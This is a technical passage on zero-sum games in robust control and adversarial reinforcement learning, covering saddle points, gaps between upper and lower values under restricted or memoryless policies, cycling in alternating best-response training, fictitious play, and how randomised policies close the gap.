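Kamalaruban and colleagues use this formulation with the signs reversed because they work with rewards. The upper and lower values of the game over weights can differ from those of the game over all policies.

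A saddle point of the full game is also a saddle point of the restricted game, with the same value, if the restricted classes contain both of its policies. Let (u*, v*) be a saddle point of the full game, and suppose that the protagonist's class U contains u* and the disturbance's class W contains v*. The saddle inequalities hold for all policies u and v, so they hold for those in U and W.

A network will rarely match u* exactly, but a close match is enough for a small gap. Suppose the full game has value V, some policy in U always keeps the cost at or below V + ε, and some policy in W always keeps it at or above V − ε. Then the restricted upper value is at most V + ε and the restricted lower value is at least V − ε, so the gap is at most 2ε. If only U contains such a policy, the protagonist can still guarantee a cost of at most V + ε, but the lower value can be much smaller than V.

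The converse is false. If W contains a single policy, any best response to it completes a saddle point, however weak that disturbance is. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the earlier link between a small gap and small gains from deviating holds for any family of strategies in a two-player zero-sum game. These are gains from switching to another strategy in the same family, so a small gap between two networks does not rule out a large gain from a push that the disturbance network cannot produce.

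### Enlarging one side's class

In both restricted values, the controller minimises over U and the disturbance maximises over W. If U grows, the controller has more policies to choose from, so neither value can rise. Similarly, if W grows, neither value can fall. The two values can move by different amounts, so the gap between them can widen or narrow.

To see this, take the earlier game

dx/dt = u + v, x(0) = 0, J = x(1)²,

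with both actions between −1 and 1. With state feedback its value is 0. If each player must hold one constant action for the whole second, then x(1) = u + v, and the one-step game's gap of 1 returns. The players can also have different classes:

| Protagonist | Disturbance | Upper value | Lower value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Constant | Feedback | 1 | 1 | 0 |
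| Feedback | Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback | Feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only the disturbance has feedback, it can learn u by doing nothing for the first δ seconds while the state drifts in the direction of u. It then pushes fully away from zero, or to the right if the state is still at zero. The final distance from zero is |u| + 1 − δ, so the disturbance guarantees a cost of at least (1 − δ)², which approaches 1 as δ shrinks. The controller can keep the cost to at most 1 by choosing u = 0.

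Letting the disturbance use feedback thus raises the lower value from 0 to 1 and closes the gap. If the protagonist can then use feedback too, both values fall from 1 to 0. The gap is zero in both cases, so a small gap does not show that the protagonist's policy class is good enough.

The protagonist can get close to 0 with a continuous policy. With u = −kx, the state stays within (1 − e⁻ᵏ)/k of zero, whatever the disturbance does. The guaranteed cost is 0.40 for k = 1 and 0.01 for k = 10, and a network can represent both policies.

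The disturbance in the second row, by contrast, uses a policy that jumps at x = 0. If its policy had to be Lipschitz in x, the final state x(1) would depend continuously on the protagonist's constant u. Since x(1) would be at least 0 for u = 1 and at most 0 for u = −1, some u in between would make x(1) = 0. The lower value would fall back to 0 and the gap of 1 would return, however large the allowed Lipschitz constant.

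### A value that only a discontinuous policy secures

The protagonist can have the same problem. Plaksin and Kalev test their algorithms on a game from Subbotin's 1995 book, which they call EscapeFromZero. A point moves in the plane for two seconds with

dx/dt = u + (2 − t)v, x(0) = 0, J = −|x(2)|.

Each action is a vector of length at most 1. The protagonist tries to end as far from zero as possible, and the disturbance weakens over time. The game's value is −0.5, and Plaksin and Kalev note that the protagonist needs a discontinuous policy to guarantee it.

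In the first second, the disturbance is the stronger player and can hold the point at zero. During the next second, the protagonist can push directly away from zero, choosing any direction if the point is exactly there. The outward speed is then at least 1 − (2 − t) = t − 1, so the point ends at least ½ from zero. This policy is discontinuous at zero because the protagonist pushes in opposite directions on opposite sides of it.

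Now suppose that the protagonist's policy u(t, x) is Lipschitz in x. A disturbance that knows the policy can bring the point back to zero at the end, in two stages:

- Until t = 1, it can cancel u and still move the point at a speed of up to 1 − t. It can therefore reach any position within ½ of zero by t = 1.
- From t = 1 on, it plays v = −u, which leaves dx/dt = (t − 1)u(t, x). Solving this equation backwards from x(2) = 0 gives a position at t = 1. The speed is at most t − 1, so that position is within ½ of zero, and the disturbance can reach it in the first stage.

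Because the policy is Lipschitz, only one run continues from that position, and it ends at zero. Every Lipschitz policy therefore guarantees a cost of only 0. In the simplest case, the policy pushes outwards with a strength proportional to x, and the point stays at zero for the whole game if the disturbance does nothing.

The lower value is still −0.5 because, once the disturbance has committed to a policy, the protagonist can plan its reply as a continuous function of time and get arbitrarily close to −0.5. Restricting the protagonist to Lipschitz policies thus creates a gap of 0.5 in a game that is separable and satisfies the Isaacs condition.

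Standard networks with finite weights are Lipschitz, so a network that outputs the force directly cannot secure any distance in this game. Adding layers does not help, because the argument holds for any Lipschitz constant. The disturbance must steer more precisely against a steep network, however, so a learned disturbance may miss the weakness and make the controller look safer than it is.

A network can still produce a discontinuous policy if it scores actions instead of outputting one. In Plaksin and Kalev's algorithms, the network estimates Q for a finite list of ten directions, and the protagonist takes the one with the lowest worst-case Q. The chosen direction can jump even though the estimates vary continuously with the state.

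### Non-convexity without a gap

The objective J(θ, ω) is usually non-convex. Another common argument concludes from this that no pure equilibrium exists, but that does not follow. Kamalaruban and colleagues argue more cautiously that the objective is far from being convex in one player's weights and concave in the other's, so methods that search for a pure equilibrium may be looking for something that does not exist.

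Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, changes a network's weights but not its policy. If J were convex in θ, averaging the original weights with the swapped ones could never leave the protagonist worse off. But averaging makes the two units identical, which can ruin a good policy, so J need not be convex. Checking convexity directly is hard even for smaller games. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) proves that the check is NP-hard in general when a player's payoff is a polynomial of degree three or more in that player's own variables.

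The second premise is that a saddle point requires convexity. Sion's theorem says only that convexity of the right kind is enough. Kamalaruban and colleagues themselves give a counterexample,

J = θ²ω² − θω, with θ and ω between −2 and 2.

This function is convex in ω for every θ, whereas the usual sufficient conditions for a saddle point require concavity, or at least quasi-concavity, in the maximiser's variable. Quasi-concavity fails at θ = 1, where the cost is at least 0 if ω ≤ 0 or ω ≥ 1, but negative in between. Yet (0, 0) is a saddle point, because J is 0 whenever θ = 0 or ω = 0, so neither player can change the cost by unilaterally moving away from it.

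Weights can also make a convex-concave game non-convex. The cost u² − v², with actions between −1 and 1, is convex in u and concave in v and has a saddle point at (0, 0). Suppose the protagonist sets u = θ³ − θ, with θ between about −1.32 and 1.32, so that u still covers every value from −1 to 1. The cost then has separate minima at θ = −1, 0 and 1, all of which give u = 0. The upper and lower values do not change, because the protagonist has the same policies as before. For the same reason, no choice of weights can remove the gap between the upper and lower values of the (u + v)² game if both players can still produce every action.

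A larger class of examples comes from games with finitely many states and actions. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) studies policies that are tables of action probabilities, with one row for each state. Both players see the state, and the game has a positive chance of ending at every step. The objective is neither convex nor concave in the tables, but Shapley proved in 1953 that the min-max and the max-min are equal.

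The expected cost is non-convex because it contains products of probabilities. Suppose a robot passes two places and crashes, at a cost of 1, if it brakes at neither. If it independently fails to brake with probability p at the first and q at the second, the expected cost is pq. The cost is 0 if the robot brakes only at the first place or only at the second. Averaging these two policies' braking probabilities at each place gives p = q = ½ and an expected cost of ¼, so the expected cost is not even quasi-convex.

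The proof of Shapley's theorem avoids this problem by considering one state at a time. With later costs held fixed, the expected cost at a state is linear in each player's action probabilities, so the stage game at that state has a value by von Neumann's theorem. The contraction argument used earlier for random takeovers then extends the result to the whole game.

Daskalakis and colleagues also show that these games satisfy two-sided gradient dominance. Against a fixed opponent, the gradient limits how far a policy can be from a best response, provided the starting states cover the other states well enough. A player who cannot improve by following the gradient is then already playing a best response, even though the objective is not convex.

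To show that no saddle point exists, one has to find a gap, meaning two numbers a > b such that the disturbance can respond to every θ with a cost of at least a, and the protagonist can respond to every ω with a cost of at most b. The game with constant actions has such a gap, with a = 1 and b = 0.

### Policies without memory

Shapley's result requires a separate row of probabilities for each state. A robot whose sensors show only part of the state may have to use the same row for several states. If the robot's network is feedforward, its action depends only on the current reading, so it cannot use its earlier actions to tell those states apart.

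In game theory, a player has perfect recall if it never forgets what it has observed or done. Garrido-Merchán points out that a recurrent network with enough capacity has perfect recall, while a feedforward network under partial observation does not. Choosing between the two architectures therefore also changes the game being played. A network that reads a limited window of past observations forgets anything older than the window.

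Forgetting can matter even without an opponent. Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, use the example of an absentminded driver who passes two junctions that look the same. Turning off at the first is worth 0, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. A driver who goes straight on with probability x at each junction expects

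x² + 4x(1 − x).

The expected payoff is largest at x = ⅔, where it equals 4/3. A pure memoryless policy gets at most 1, and a driver who remembers the first junction gets 4.

When a controller faces an opponent, forgetting its earlier moves can leave a gap between the upper and lower values even if both players may randomise. Suppose a robot must get round an obstacle in two moves, each left or right. Before the first move, the disturbance secretly blocks one side. The robot succeeds only if both moves go to the unblocked side. Success costs 0, failure costs 1, and the sensor reading is the same before both moves.

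A feedforward policy goes left with some probability p at each move. If the disturbance blocks the right, the robot succeeds with probability p², and if it blocks the left, with probability (1 − p)². The smaller of these is at most ¼, reached at p = ½, so the upper value of the failure probability is ¾. If the disturbance commits first, its best choice is to block each side half the time. The robot can then always go left and succeed half the time, so the lower value is ½. The two values differ by ¼, so this game has no saddle point in memoryless policies, random or deterministic.

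A robot that remembers its first move can toss a coin once and repeat the result, which guarantees a cost of ½. A memoryless robot can achieve the same by randomly choosing one of two networks at the start of each run, one that always goes left and one that always goes right. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, as opposed to a behavioural strategy, which randomises separately at each decision. Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two are equally powerful for players with perfect recall. Without perfect recall, a mixed strategy can guarantee a lower cost than any behavioural strategy, as it does here.

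The obstacle game is a variation on the "forgetful penalty shoot-out" of Tewolde and colleagues, which is based on a 2008 example by Wichardt. A footballer chooses a direction before the whistle, forgets it, and chooses again just before kicking. The shot works only if the two choices match, and the goalkeeper must guess the side. If both players toss coins at every decision, the footballer can raise the expected payoff from 0 to 1 by always shooting to one side. With the payoffs Tewolde and colleagues use, the gap is 1.

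A designer has no quick general test for whether a game has a behavioural equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues prove that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete to distinguish games that have one from games that lack even an approximate one. Researchers believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. The result holds even if no player ever faces the same decision twice without noticing.

Some methods can determine whether a particular game has a behavioural equilibrium. Zheng and colleagues use the fact that the expected cost is a polynomial in the action probabilities, like p² in the obstacle game. They solve a series of increasingly precise convex approximations, which either converge to a behavioural equilibrium or certify that none exists. For almost all games, the series ends after finitely many steps. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for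 a behavioural equilibrium to exist in two-player games where players forget only their own actions.

If there is no equilibrium, the designer can still look for the policy with the best guarantee. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026), which uses rewards rather than costs, calls this the behavioural max-min strategy. In the obstacle game, this policy is p = ½, with a guaranteed cost of ¾.

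### Local and global saddle points

Training changes weights in small steps, so it mostly compares a network with its neighbours. A pair (θ*, ω*) is a local saddle point if, for some radius r > 0,

J(θ*, ω) ≤ J(θ*, ω*) ≤ J(θ, ω*)

for every θ within r of θ* and every ω within r of ω*. The saddle points in the earlier sections are global, meaning that the inequalities hold for all available choices.

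A game can have a local saddle point and still have a gap. Let both actions lie between −1 and 1, and let

J = (u + v)² − 2v²(1 − v²).

This is the earlier (u + v)² cost, reduced for intermediate pushes. At u = 0 it equals −v² + 2v⁴, which is negative for small nonzero pushes, and at v = 0 it equals u², which is never negative. So (0, 0) is a local saddle point with a cost of 0, and a search that tries only small changes in v from there will settle on not pushing. But a full push in either direction raises the cost to 1, and the protagonist has no fixed u that keeps the cost below 1 against both directions. The upper value is therefore 1 and the lower value is 0, the same as without the reduction.

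The choice of weights can create local saddle points as well. The cost (u + 0.8)² − v² has only one saddle point, local or global, at u = −0.8 and v = 0. If the protagonist again sets u = θ³ − θ, then u has a local minimum of about −0.38 at θ ≈ 0.58. Any small change in θ moves u further from −0.8, so θ ≈ 0.58 and v = 0 form a local saddle point with a cost of about 0.17. The best choice, θ ≈ −1.28, reduces the cost to 0.

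A point where both gradients vanish may not even be a local saddle point. In the game with cost θ²ω² − θω, both gradients vanish wherever θω = ½, and Kamalaruban and colleagues show that gradient methods can end up at such points. At θ = 1 and ω = ½, the cost is −¼. The controller cannot lower it by changing θ, but any other ω would raise it, and ω = −2 raises it to 6.

Tewolde and colleagues note that games of imperfect recall always have a pair of behavioural strategies at which neither player can improve by following their gradient, even if the game has no equilibrium. In the obstacle game, the robot using p = ½ and the disturbance blocking each side half the time form such a pair. If the robot changes p to ½ + d, its expected cost falls from ¾ to ¾ − d², so even a small change helps. Going left every time lowers the cost to ½.

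## Why alternating best responses never settle

Pinto and colleagues train the two players in alternate phases until the policies converge. If each phase runs long enough to find an exact best response and the game has no saddle point, the policies never converge. With shorter phases, they can converge even without a saddle point.

Let u_k and v_k be the controller's and the disturbance's policies after round k. In each round, the controller first switches to u_k, a best response to v_{k−1}. The disturbance then switches to v_k, a best response to u_k.

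### Stopping, converging and cycling

If a phase changes nothing, the players have reached a saddle point. Suppose the protagonist keeps its policy, so that u_{k+1} = u_k. Then u_k is a best response to v_k, and v_k was already a best response to u_k, so neither side can gain by deviating alone. The same argument works if the disturbance keeps its policy. (The players can still leave a saddle point if another policy does equally well and the learning algorithm happens to pick it.)

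The policies might also approach a limit without ever reaching it. Suppose that both policy classes are compact, J is continuous, u_k approaches u* and v_k approaches v*. Because each policy is a best response, for every u and v

J(u_k, v) ≤ J(u_k, v_k) and J(u_{k+1}, v_k) ≤ J(u, v_k).

As k grows, continuity turns these into

J(u*, v) ≤ J(u*, v*) ≤ J(u, v*),

so the limit is a saddle point. Compactness ensures that best responses exist and that the limit belongs to the policy classes. If there is no saddle point, the sequence therefore cannot converge.

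After the disturbance's phase, the cost is max_v J(u_k, v), which is at least V⁺. After the protagonist's next phase, it is min_u J(u, v_k), which is at most V⁻. So from the second phase on, every phase changes the cost by at least the gap V⁺ − V⁻, whatever the shape of J.

Suppose that each side has finitely many policies and always breaks ties in the same way. Then v_k determines u_{k+1}, which determines v_{k+1}. The disturbance must eventually repeat one of its policies, and from then on the whole sequence repeats. If the cycle had only one policy per side, that pair would be a saddle point, so without a saddle point the cycle has at least two policies per side and takes at least four phases.

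Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, study how long such cycles are when the payoffs are random. The expected number of saddle points in a zero-sum table with n policies per side is (n!)²/(2n − 1)!. This is also the probability that the table has a saddle point, because it almost never has more than one. It is 0.3 for n = 3 and about 1 in 9,000 for n = 10. The length of the longest cycle is of order √n, and the expected number of different cycles grows like ½ log n.

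These figures are only a rough guide to control problems, where similar policies have similar costs. Computers store network weights with finite precision, so the cycle result technically covers neural networks too. But there are so many possible networks that a training run could end long before it repeats one.

### How close both sides can get

The exploitability of a pair (u, v) is

max_v′ J(u, v′) − min_u′ J(u′, v).

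By weak duality, the two sides' possible gains from switching to a best response add up to at least the gap, so at least one side can always gain half the gap or more.

No higher bound holds for every game and every pair, because the exploitability equals the gap when u achieves the upper value and v achieves the lower value. In the obstacle game with blended commands and α = 0.1, the upper value is 0.36 and the lower value is 0.19, and the pair u = 1, v = 0 has an exploitability of 0.17. The protagonist cannot gain by deviating from this pair, but the disturbance can gain 0.17 by pushing back.

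The bound also covers approximate best responses. If each phase gets within ε of a best response and the policies converge, the limit argument above shows that each side could gain at most ε at the limit, so the gap is at most 2ε. In the obstacle game, training cannot converge if every phase gets within 0.08 of a best response.

An engineer who trains pure policies until exploitability falls below a tolerance should therefore expect training never to stop if the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the game's upper and lower values. If both sides may randomise, these values agree in this game and the lower bound on exploitability falls to zero.

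### The cycle in the obstacle game

In this game, the executed command is a = 0.9u + 0.1v and the cost is 1 − a². Starting from u = 1 and v = −1, exact best responses give:

| Phase | u | v | Executed command a | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Protagonist switches | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Disturbance switches | −1 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.36 |
| Protagonist switches | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
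| Disturbance switches | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.36 |

The last row matches the first, so the cycle repeats forever. When the disturbance pushes left, the protagonist steps left to use the push. The disturbance then pushes right, and the protagonist follows it to the right. The cost changes by 0.36 in each phase, more than twice the gap.

The cycle does not harm the controller here, because both u = 1 and u = −1 guarantee the upper value of 0.36. An engineer who stops training after any phase gets the best pure policy. In the game with cost (u + v)², the controller also alternates between −1 and 1, but those actions have the highest worst-case cost, so stopping after any phase gives the worst pure policy.

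### Where small steps come to rest

Practical algorithms rarely find exact best responses. In their experiments with the noisy model, Tessler and colleagues updated the protagonist with one gradient step for each step of the disturbance.

At u = 1 and v = −1 in the obstacle game, the derivative of the cost is −1.44 in u and −0.16 in v. The protagonist would lower the cost by increasing u, but u is already at its upper limit. The disturbance would raise the cost by decreasing v, but v is already at its lower limit. Gradient steps therefore leave both where they are.

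The pair u = 1, v = −1 is a local saddle point. No other push raises the cost when u = 1. Against v = −1, the protagonist can lower the cost only by jumping to a value of u below −7/9, because every value in between brings the robot closer to the obstacle. An exact best response makes that jump, but a small gradient step does not.

Gradient learning leads from almost every starting point to u = 1 and v = −1, or to the opposite corner, u = −1 and v = 1. If a is positive, the gradients push u up and v down. With equal step sizes, a stays positive because the protagonist has more influence on it, so the players end at the first corner. If a is negative, they end at the second. Gradient learning therefore converges even though the game has no saddle point, and finds a controller that achieves the upper value. The exploitability at either corner is still 0.36, because the protagonist could lower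 the cost to 0 by switching sides.

Gradient steps can also settle at a bad controller. In the (u + v)² game, suppose the net force u + v starts positive. The protagonist lowers u and the disturbance raises v at the same rate, so the net force stays constant until v reaches 1. The protagonist then keeps lowering u toward −1, where it cancels the disturbance. The training cost and both gradients approach 0, but the controller's worst-case cost is 4. Even a little noise can upset this balance by pushing v slightly below 1, which makes the net force negative, and the players then drift to the opposite corner.

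The result improves if the disturbance finds an exact best response after each small controller step. The disturbance chooses v = 1 when u is positive and v = −1 when u is negative, so the controller's gradient step always moves u back towards zero. With a step size of 0.01, u ends up within 0.02 of zero and guarantees a cost of at most about 1.04. The disturbance keeps jumping between 1 and −1, but the controller has practically settled. This version in effect minimises the worst-case cost, so it does not need a saddle point.

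### Cycles in games with a saddle point

A cycle in training does not prove that the game lacks a saddle point. Let the cost be uv, with both actions between −1 and 1. The pair (0, 0) is a saddle point, because the cost is zero whenever either action is zero. But if v = 1, the protagonist's best response is u = −1. The disturbance then switches to v = −1, the protagonist to u = 1, and the disturbance back to v = 1. This cycle has the same form as the one in the obstacle game, although the gap here is zero.

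Small gradient steps do not settle in this game either. In continuous time, the actions circle (0, 0) at a constant distance. If both players take finite steps of size η at the same time, each step multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²), so the actions slowly spiral outwards. The same game arises when each player uses a biased coin to choose between −1 and 1, with u and v as the average actions. *Evolutionary Dynamics and Φ-Regret Minimization in Games* (2021) finds similar orbits for another smooth learning rule. In games with two actions per player and no pure equilibrium, the probabilities cycle, but their averages over time converge to the mixed equilibrium.

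Adding some curvature stops the gradient steps from circling but not the best responses. Let the cost be

J = ½u² + 2uv − ½v².

This function is strictly convex in u and strictly concave in v, and its only saddle point is (0, 0). The best response to v is −2v, and the best response to u is 2u, with both limited to the range from −1 to 1. Exact best responses overshoot the saddle point. Starting from v = 0.1, the players choose u = −0.2, v = −0.4, u = 0.8 and v = 1, then keep jumping between −1 and 1. Simultaneous gradient steps, by contrast, spiral into (0, 0) as long as the step size is below 0.4.

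The same problem occurs in many finite games. Karelas and colleagues cite a result that, in large random games, players who take turns in a fixed order rarely reach a pure equilibrium, even if one exists.

Alternating best responses can also fail without cycling. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with the dynamics

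x′ = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15v

and a cost of x² + u² − 2.0736v² per step. The players use linear policies, u = −Kx and v = −Lx, and there is a saddle point at about K = −5.50 and L = 0.88. The protagonist starts with K = −6.6, for which the disturbance's best response is L ≈ −2.56.

The controller now has no best response. With L fixed, each step costs (1 + K² − 13.6)x². If the controller chooses K ≈ −2.92, the state never shrinks and each step costs about −4x², so the total cost falls without limit. The penalty on the disturbance's force lowers the controller's cost, which removes the incentive to stabilise the system. In the experiment, gradient steps on K led straight to an unstable system, even with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰.

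Zhang and colleagues fix this by having the protagonist take one small step per round while the disturbance finds its full best response. They prove that if the first controller achieves the H-infinity bound, every later one does too. The controllers then converge to the saddle-point policy at a rate of 1/N over N rounds. The first controller must do more than stabilise the undisturbed system. With K = −4.6, for example, the system is stable when v is zero, but the disturbance can raise the cost without limit.

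### Best responses to the average

Players who alternate best responses react only to the opponent's latest policy. In fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1951, each player instead treats the frequencies of all the opponent's past actions as probabilities and chooses a best response to that mixture. The actions can keep changing forever, but in finite zero-sum games their frequencies converge to equilibrium. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) credits Robinson with proving this convergence, also in 1951.

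A continuous-time version makes the reason visible. Let p and q be the players' mixtures, b a best response to q, and c a best response to p. The mixtures move towards these best responses:

dp/dt = b − p and dq/dt = c − q.

Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2007) note that this is fictitious play with time rescaled. Let F = max_v J(p, v) be the protagonist's guarantee and G = min_u J(u, q) the disturbance's. The expected cost is linear in each mixture, and when a maximum or minimum changes, the change in the best response itself has no first-order effect. So

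dF/dt = J(b, c) − F and dG/dt = J(b, c) − G.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d(F − G)/dt = −(F − G), so the exploitability F − G shrinks like e^(−t). *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* attributes this kind of proof to Harris (1998). In the original time scale of fictitious play, the rate becomes 1/t. Play in discrete rounds can converge much more slowly.

In the obstacle game, one could try to get the same benefit by averaging the four-step cycle, in which each player uses −1 half the time and 1 the other half. For the protagonist, this mixture is the coin toss that guarantees 0.19, so it is optimal.

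For the disturbance, the same mixture is not optimal. Against an action u, the expected cost is

1 − (0.81u² + 0.01),

which the protagonist can lower to 0.18 by choosing u = 1 or u = −1. The disturbance could guarantee 0.19 by not pushing at all, but the cycle never includes v = 0, so averaging the cycle cannot find it.

Fictitious play does find the mixed equilibrium. If m is the average of the protagonist's past actions, each of which is −1 or 1, the disturbance's best response is −9m, limited to the range from −1 to 1. When the protagonist has played each action between 4/9 and 5/9 of the time, the disturbance pushes with less than full force, and its push approaches zero as the two frequencies approach one half.

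In the (u + v)² game, averaging the moves in the cycle produces an optimal strategy for the disturbance but not for the controller. The disturbance guarantees an expected cost of at least 1 by mixing −1 and 1 equally. The same mixture for the controller allows an expected cost as high as 2, although u = 0 would keep the cost to at most 1.

The average here has to be a mixture of policies, because the protagonist's average action in the obstacle game is u = 0, which steers the robot into the obstacle at a cost of at least 0.99. Responding to average actions works if the cost is convex in u and concave in v, the case that Hofbauer and Sorin studied in 2006. With the cost uv, for example, the average actions converge to the saddle point at (0, 0), even though the latest best responses keep jumping.

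Another method keeps a list of policies for each side, solves the game restricted to those lists, and adds a best response to the restricted solution in every round. *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (2021) proves that this method finds an equilibrium of any finite game in finitely many steps. In the obstacle game, if the lists start with u = 1 and v = −1, they soon contain −1 and 1 for both players, and the restricted game has a value of 0.18. The disturbance's best response to the protagonist's coin toss between −1 and 1 is v = 0. Adding it raises the value to 0.19, and the method stops because neither player can improve.

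When the game has several states, the stage game at each state also depends on later costs, which change as the players learn. Leslie, Perkins and Xu (2020) prove that continuous-time best responses in mixed policies still converge in discounted zero-sum games, provided the players update at two different rates. *Fictitious play in zero-sum stochastic games* (2020) also uses two rates. Each player has its own estimate of later costs, and the two estimates may differ, so the stage game they are learning need not be zero-sum at first. The paper shows that this difference eventually vanishes.

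Even fictitious play may never settle on one mixture. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) shows that when a player has more than one optimal mixture, the frequencies converge to the set of optimal mixtures but can keep moving within it. This movement is harmless because the exploitability still goes to zero.

### Finding the cause of a cycle

Exact best responses go through the same four pairs of actions in all four games in this table, although two of the games have saddle points. Small gradient steps, by contrast, behave differently:

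| Cost | Gap | Small gradient steps | Exploitability where they rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − (0.9u + 0.1v)² | 0.17 | rest at (1, −1) or (−1, 1) | 0.36 |
| (u + v)² | 1 | rest at (1, −1) or (−1, 1) | 4 |
| uv | 0 | circle around (0, 0) | none |
| ½u² + 2uv − ½v² | 0 | settle at (0, 0) | 0 |

An engineer should first check that the best responses exist and that the learning algorithm can find them. If the state or the cost keeps growing as a phase gets longer, there may be no best response, as in the example by Zhang and colleagues. According to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, a disturbance that is too strong can also destabilise both the system and the learning. If several training runs against the same frozen opponent end with very different costs, the algorithm is failing to solve even the one-player problem.

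The next test is to shorten the phases and measure exploitability with newly trained best responses. If the policies settle and exploitability falls close to zero, the game has at least an approximate saddle point, and the longer phases were overshooting it. If the policies settle but exploitability stays high, they have probably reached a local saddle point or another point where the gradients vanish, which can happen with or without a gap.

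To measure the gap, an engineer has to estimate the upper and lower values separately. For the upper value, the engineer searches for the controller with the lowest worst-case cost and trains a new disturbance against each candidate. For the lower value, the roles are reversed. Policies saved from a cycle are not enough to estimate these values. In the game with cost uv, the cycle contains only −1 and 1, which gives estimates of 1 and −1 and suggests a gap of 2. Including zero for both players would show that the gap is zero.

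The estimated gap is too large if the search misses the best controller or the best disturbance. It is too small if the newly trained opponents are weaker than true best responses, because a controller's worst case then looks too low and a disturbance's guarantee looks too high. An estimate near zero is therefore convincing only if the opponents are strong, and a large estimate only if the search for candidates was thorough.

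## What randomised policies restore

Randomising can often close the gap between the upper and lower values, as long as the disturbance cannot see the protagonist's draw before acting. Von Neumann's theorem guarantees that the gap closes when the costs form a finite table. Control problems with continuous actions, such as forces on a robot, need a version of the theorem that allows infinitely many actions.

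### Glicksberg's theorem

Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, supplied that version. For a zero-sum game, it has two premises:

- Each player's set of choices is compact. A closed and bounded set of forces qualifies.
- The cost J is continuous in the two choices together.

Each player then has a mixture, a probability distribution over its choices, and the two mixtures form a saddle point for the expected cost. J can have any shape, so the theorem covers the (u + v)² game and a one-step game with cost cos(u + v).

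Randomising supplies convexity, so it need not be assumed. As in von Neumann's theorem, the mixtures form convex sets and the expected cost is linear in each mixture, so Sion's theorem applies. Glicksberg instead used a fixed-point argument, which also covers games that are not zero-sum. He showed that the best-response map has a fixed point, which is a pair of mixtures that are best responses to each other.

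The choices can also be whole policies. If a designer limits each network's weights to a closed and bounded range, the set of possible weights is compact. If J(θ, ω) is also continuous in both players' weights, the game has a saddle point in which each player draws a network at random before the run.

### When the cost jumps

A game whose cost jumps can still have a saddle point in randomised policies. In Sion's counterexample from the first section, the upper value was 1 and the lower value was 0 with pure policies. If the protagonist chooses u = 0 or u = 1 with equal probability, and the disturbance does the same with v = 0 and v = 1, each guarantees an expected cost of ½.

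Sion and Wolfe published a game in 1957 in which the gap remains even with randomised policies. The players choose numbers u and v from 0 to 1. The cost is −1 if u lies strictly between v and v + ½, 0 if u equals v or v + ½, and 1 otherwise.

The disturbance can guarantee an expected cost of at least 1/3 by choosing 0, ½ or 1 with equal probability. The protagonist can keep the expected cost to at most 3/7 by choosing ¼, ½ and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Neither can do better, so a gap of 2/21, or about 0.095, remains.

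The disturbance cannot guarantee more than 1/3. Any mixture that did would have to put a probability of more than 1/3 on values of v below ½, because only those give a positive cost against u = 1. The protagonist could then choose a u just below ½ that still exceeds v with a probability of more than 1/3. The cost is −1 in those cases and at most 1 otherwise, so the expected cost would be below 1/3. How close u must be to ½ depends on the mixture, so no single u works against all mixtures.

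The result depends on how the game scores the two borderline cases, u = v and u = v + ½. If both cost 1, the disturbance can choose v = 1, which costs 1 whatever u is, so the value is 1. If both cost −1, the value is 0. In general, the upper and lower values over mixtures agree if the cost is semicontinuous, meaning that it takes the higher value at every jump or the lower value at every jump. One player may then get arbitrarily close to its guarantee without reaching it. A simulator that adds a fixed penalty for falling meets this condition if it always counts borderline cases as falls and the costs and motion are otherwise continuous.

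### The obstacle game with a biased coin

The obstacle game with blended commands has a continuous cost, 1 − (0.9u + 0.1v)², so Glicksberg's theorem applies. Suppose the protagonist chooses between u = 1 and u = −1 with a coin that may be biased, and let m be the average of u. The expected cost is

0.19 − 0.18mv − 0.01v².

With a fair coin, m is zero, which gives the saddle point found earlier, with v = 0 and a value of 0.19.

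The coin doesn't have to be exactly fair. For a small bias m, the disturbance's best reply is v = −9m, which raises the cost by 0.81m². A coin that lands on one side 55% of the time guarantees a cost of at most 0.198, and a 75% coin guarantees at most 0.27.

### Games without the Isaacs condition

In continuous time, a player can draw new actions repeatedly, and the opponent can react to earlier draws. Buckdahn and colleagues show that such a game has a value even if the Isaacs condition fails. They divide the time from 0 to T into intervals and give each player a new random number at the start of each interval. The two numbers are independent of each other and of all earlier ones. During an interval, a player can use its own new number and everything that happened before the interval, but not the opponent's new number.

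The players use the delayed strategies described earlier, so any two strategies still produce exactly one run for each set of random numbers. For each grid of intervals, the game has an upper and a lower value for the expected cost. Buckdahn and colleagues assume compact action sets and a final cost g. They also assume that f and g are bounded, f is continuous, and both are Lipschitz in the state. As the longest interval shrinks to zero, both values converge to the unique bounded viscosity solution of

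∂V/∂t + min_μ max_ν ∬ ∇V · f(t, x, u, v) μ(du) ν(dv) = 0, with V(T, x) = g(x).

Here μ and ν are probability distributions over the two players' actions. The double integral is the Hamiltonian averaged over both.

The proof first shows that the values on a grid satisfy dynamic programming, which lets us analyse each interval separately. Because the players' actions within an interval are independent given the past, the expected change in V depends only on their distributions μ and ν. This change is linear in each distribution, so its min-max and max-min are equal. In effect, the Isaacs condition always holds for distributions over actions.

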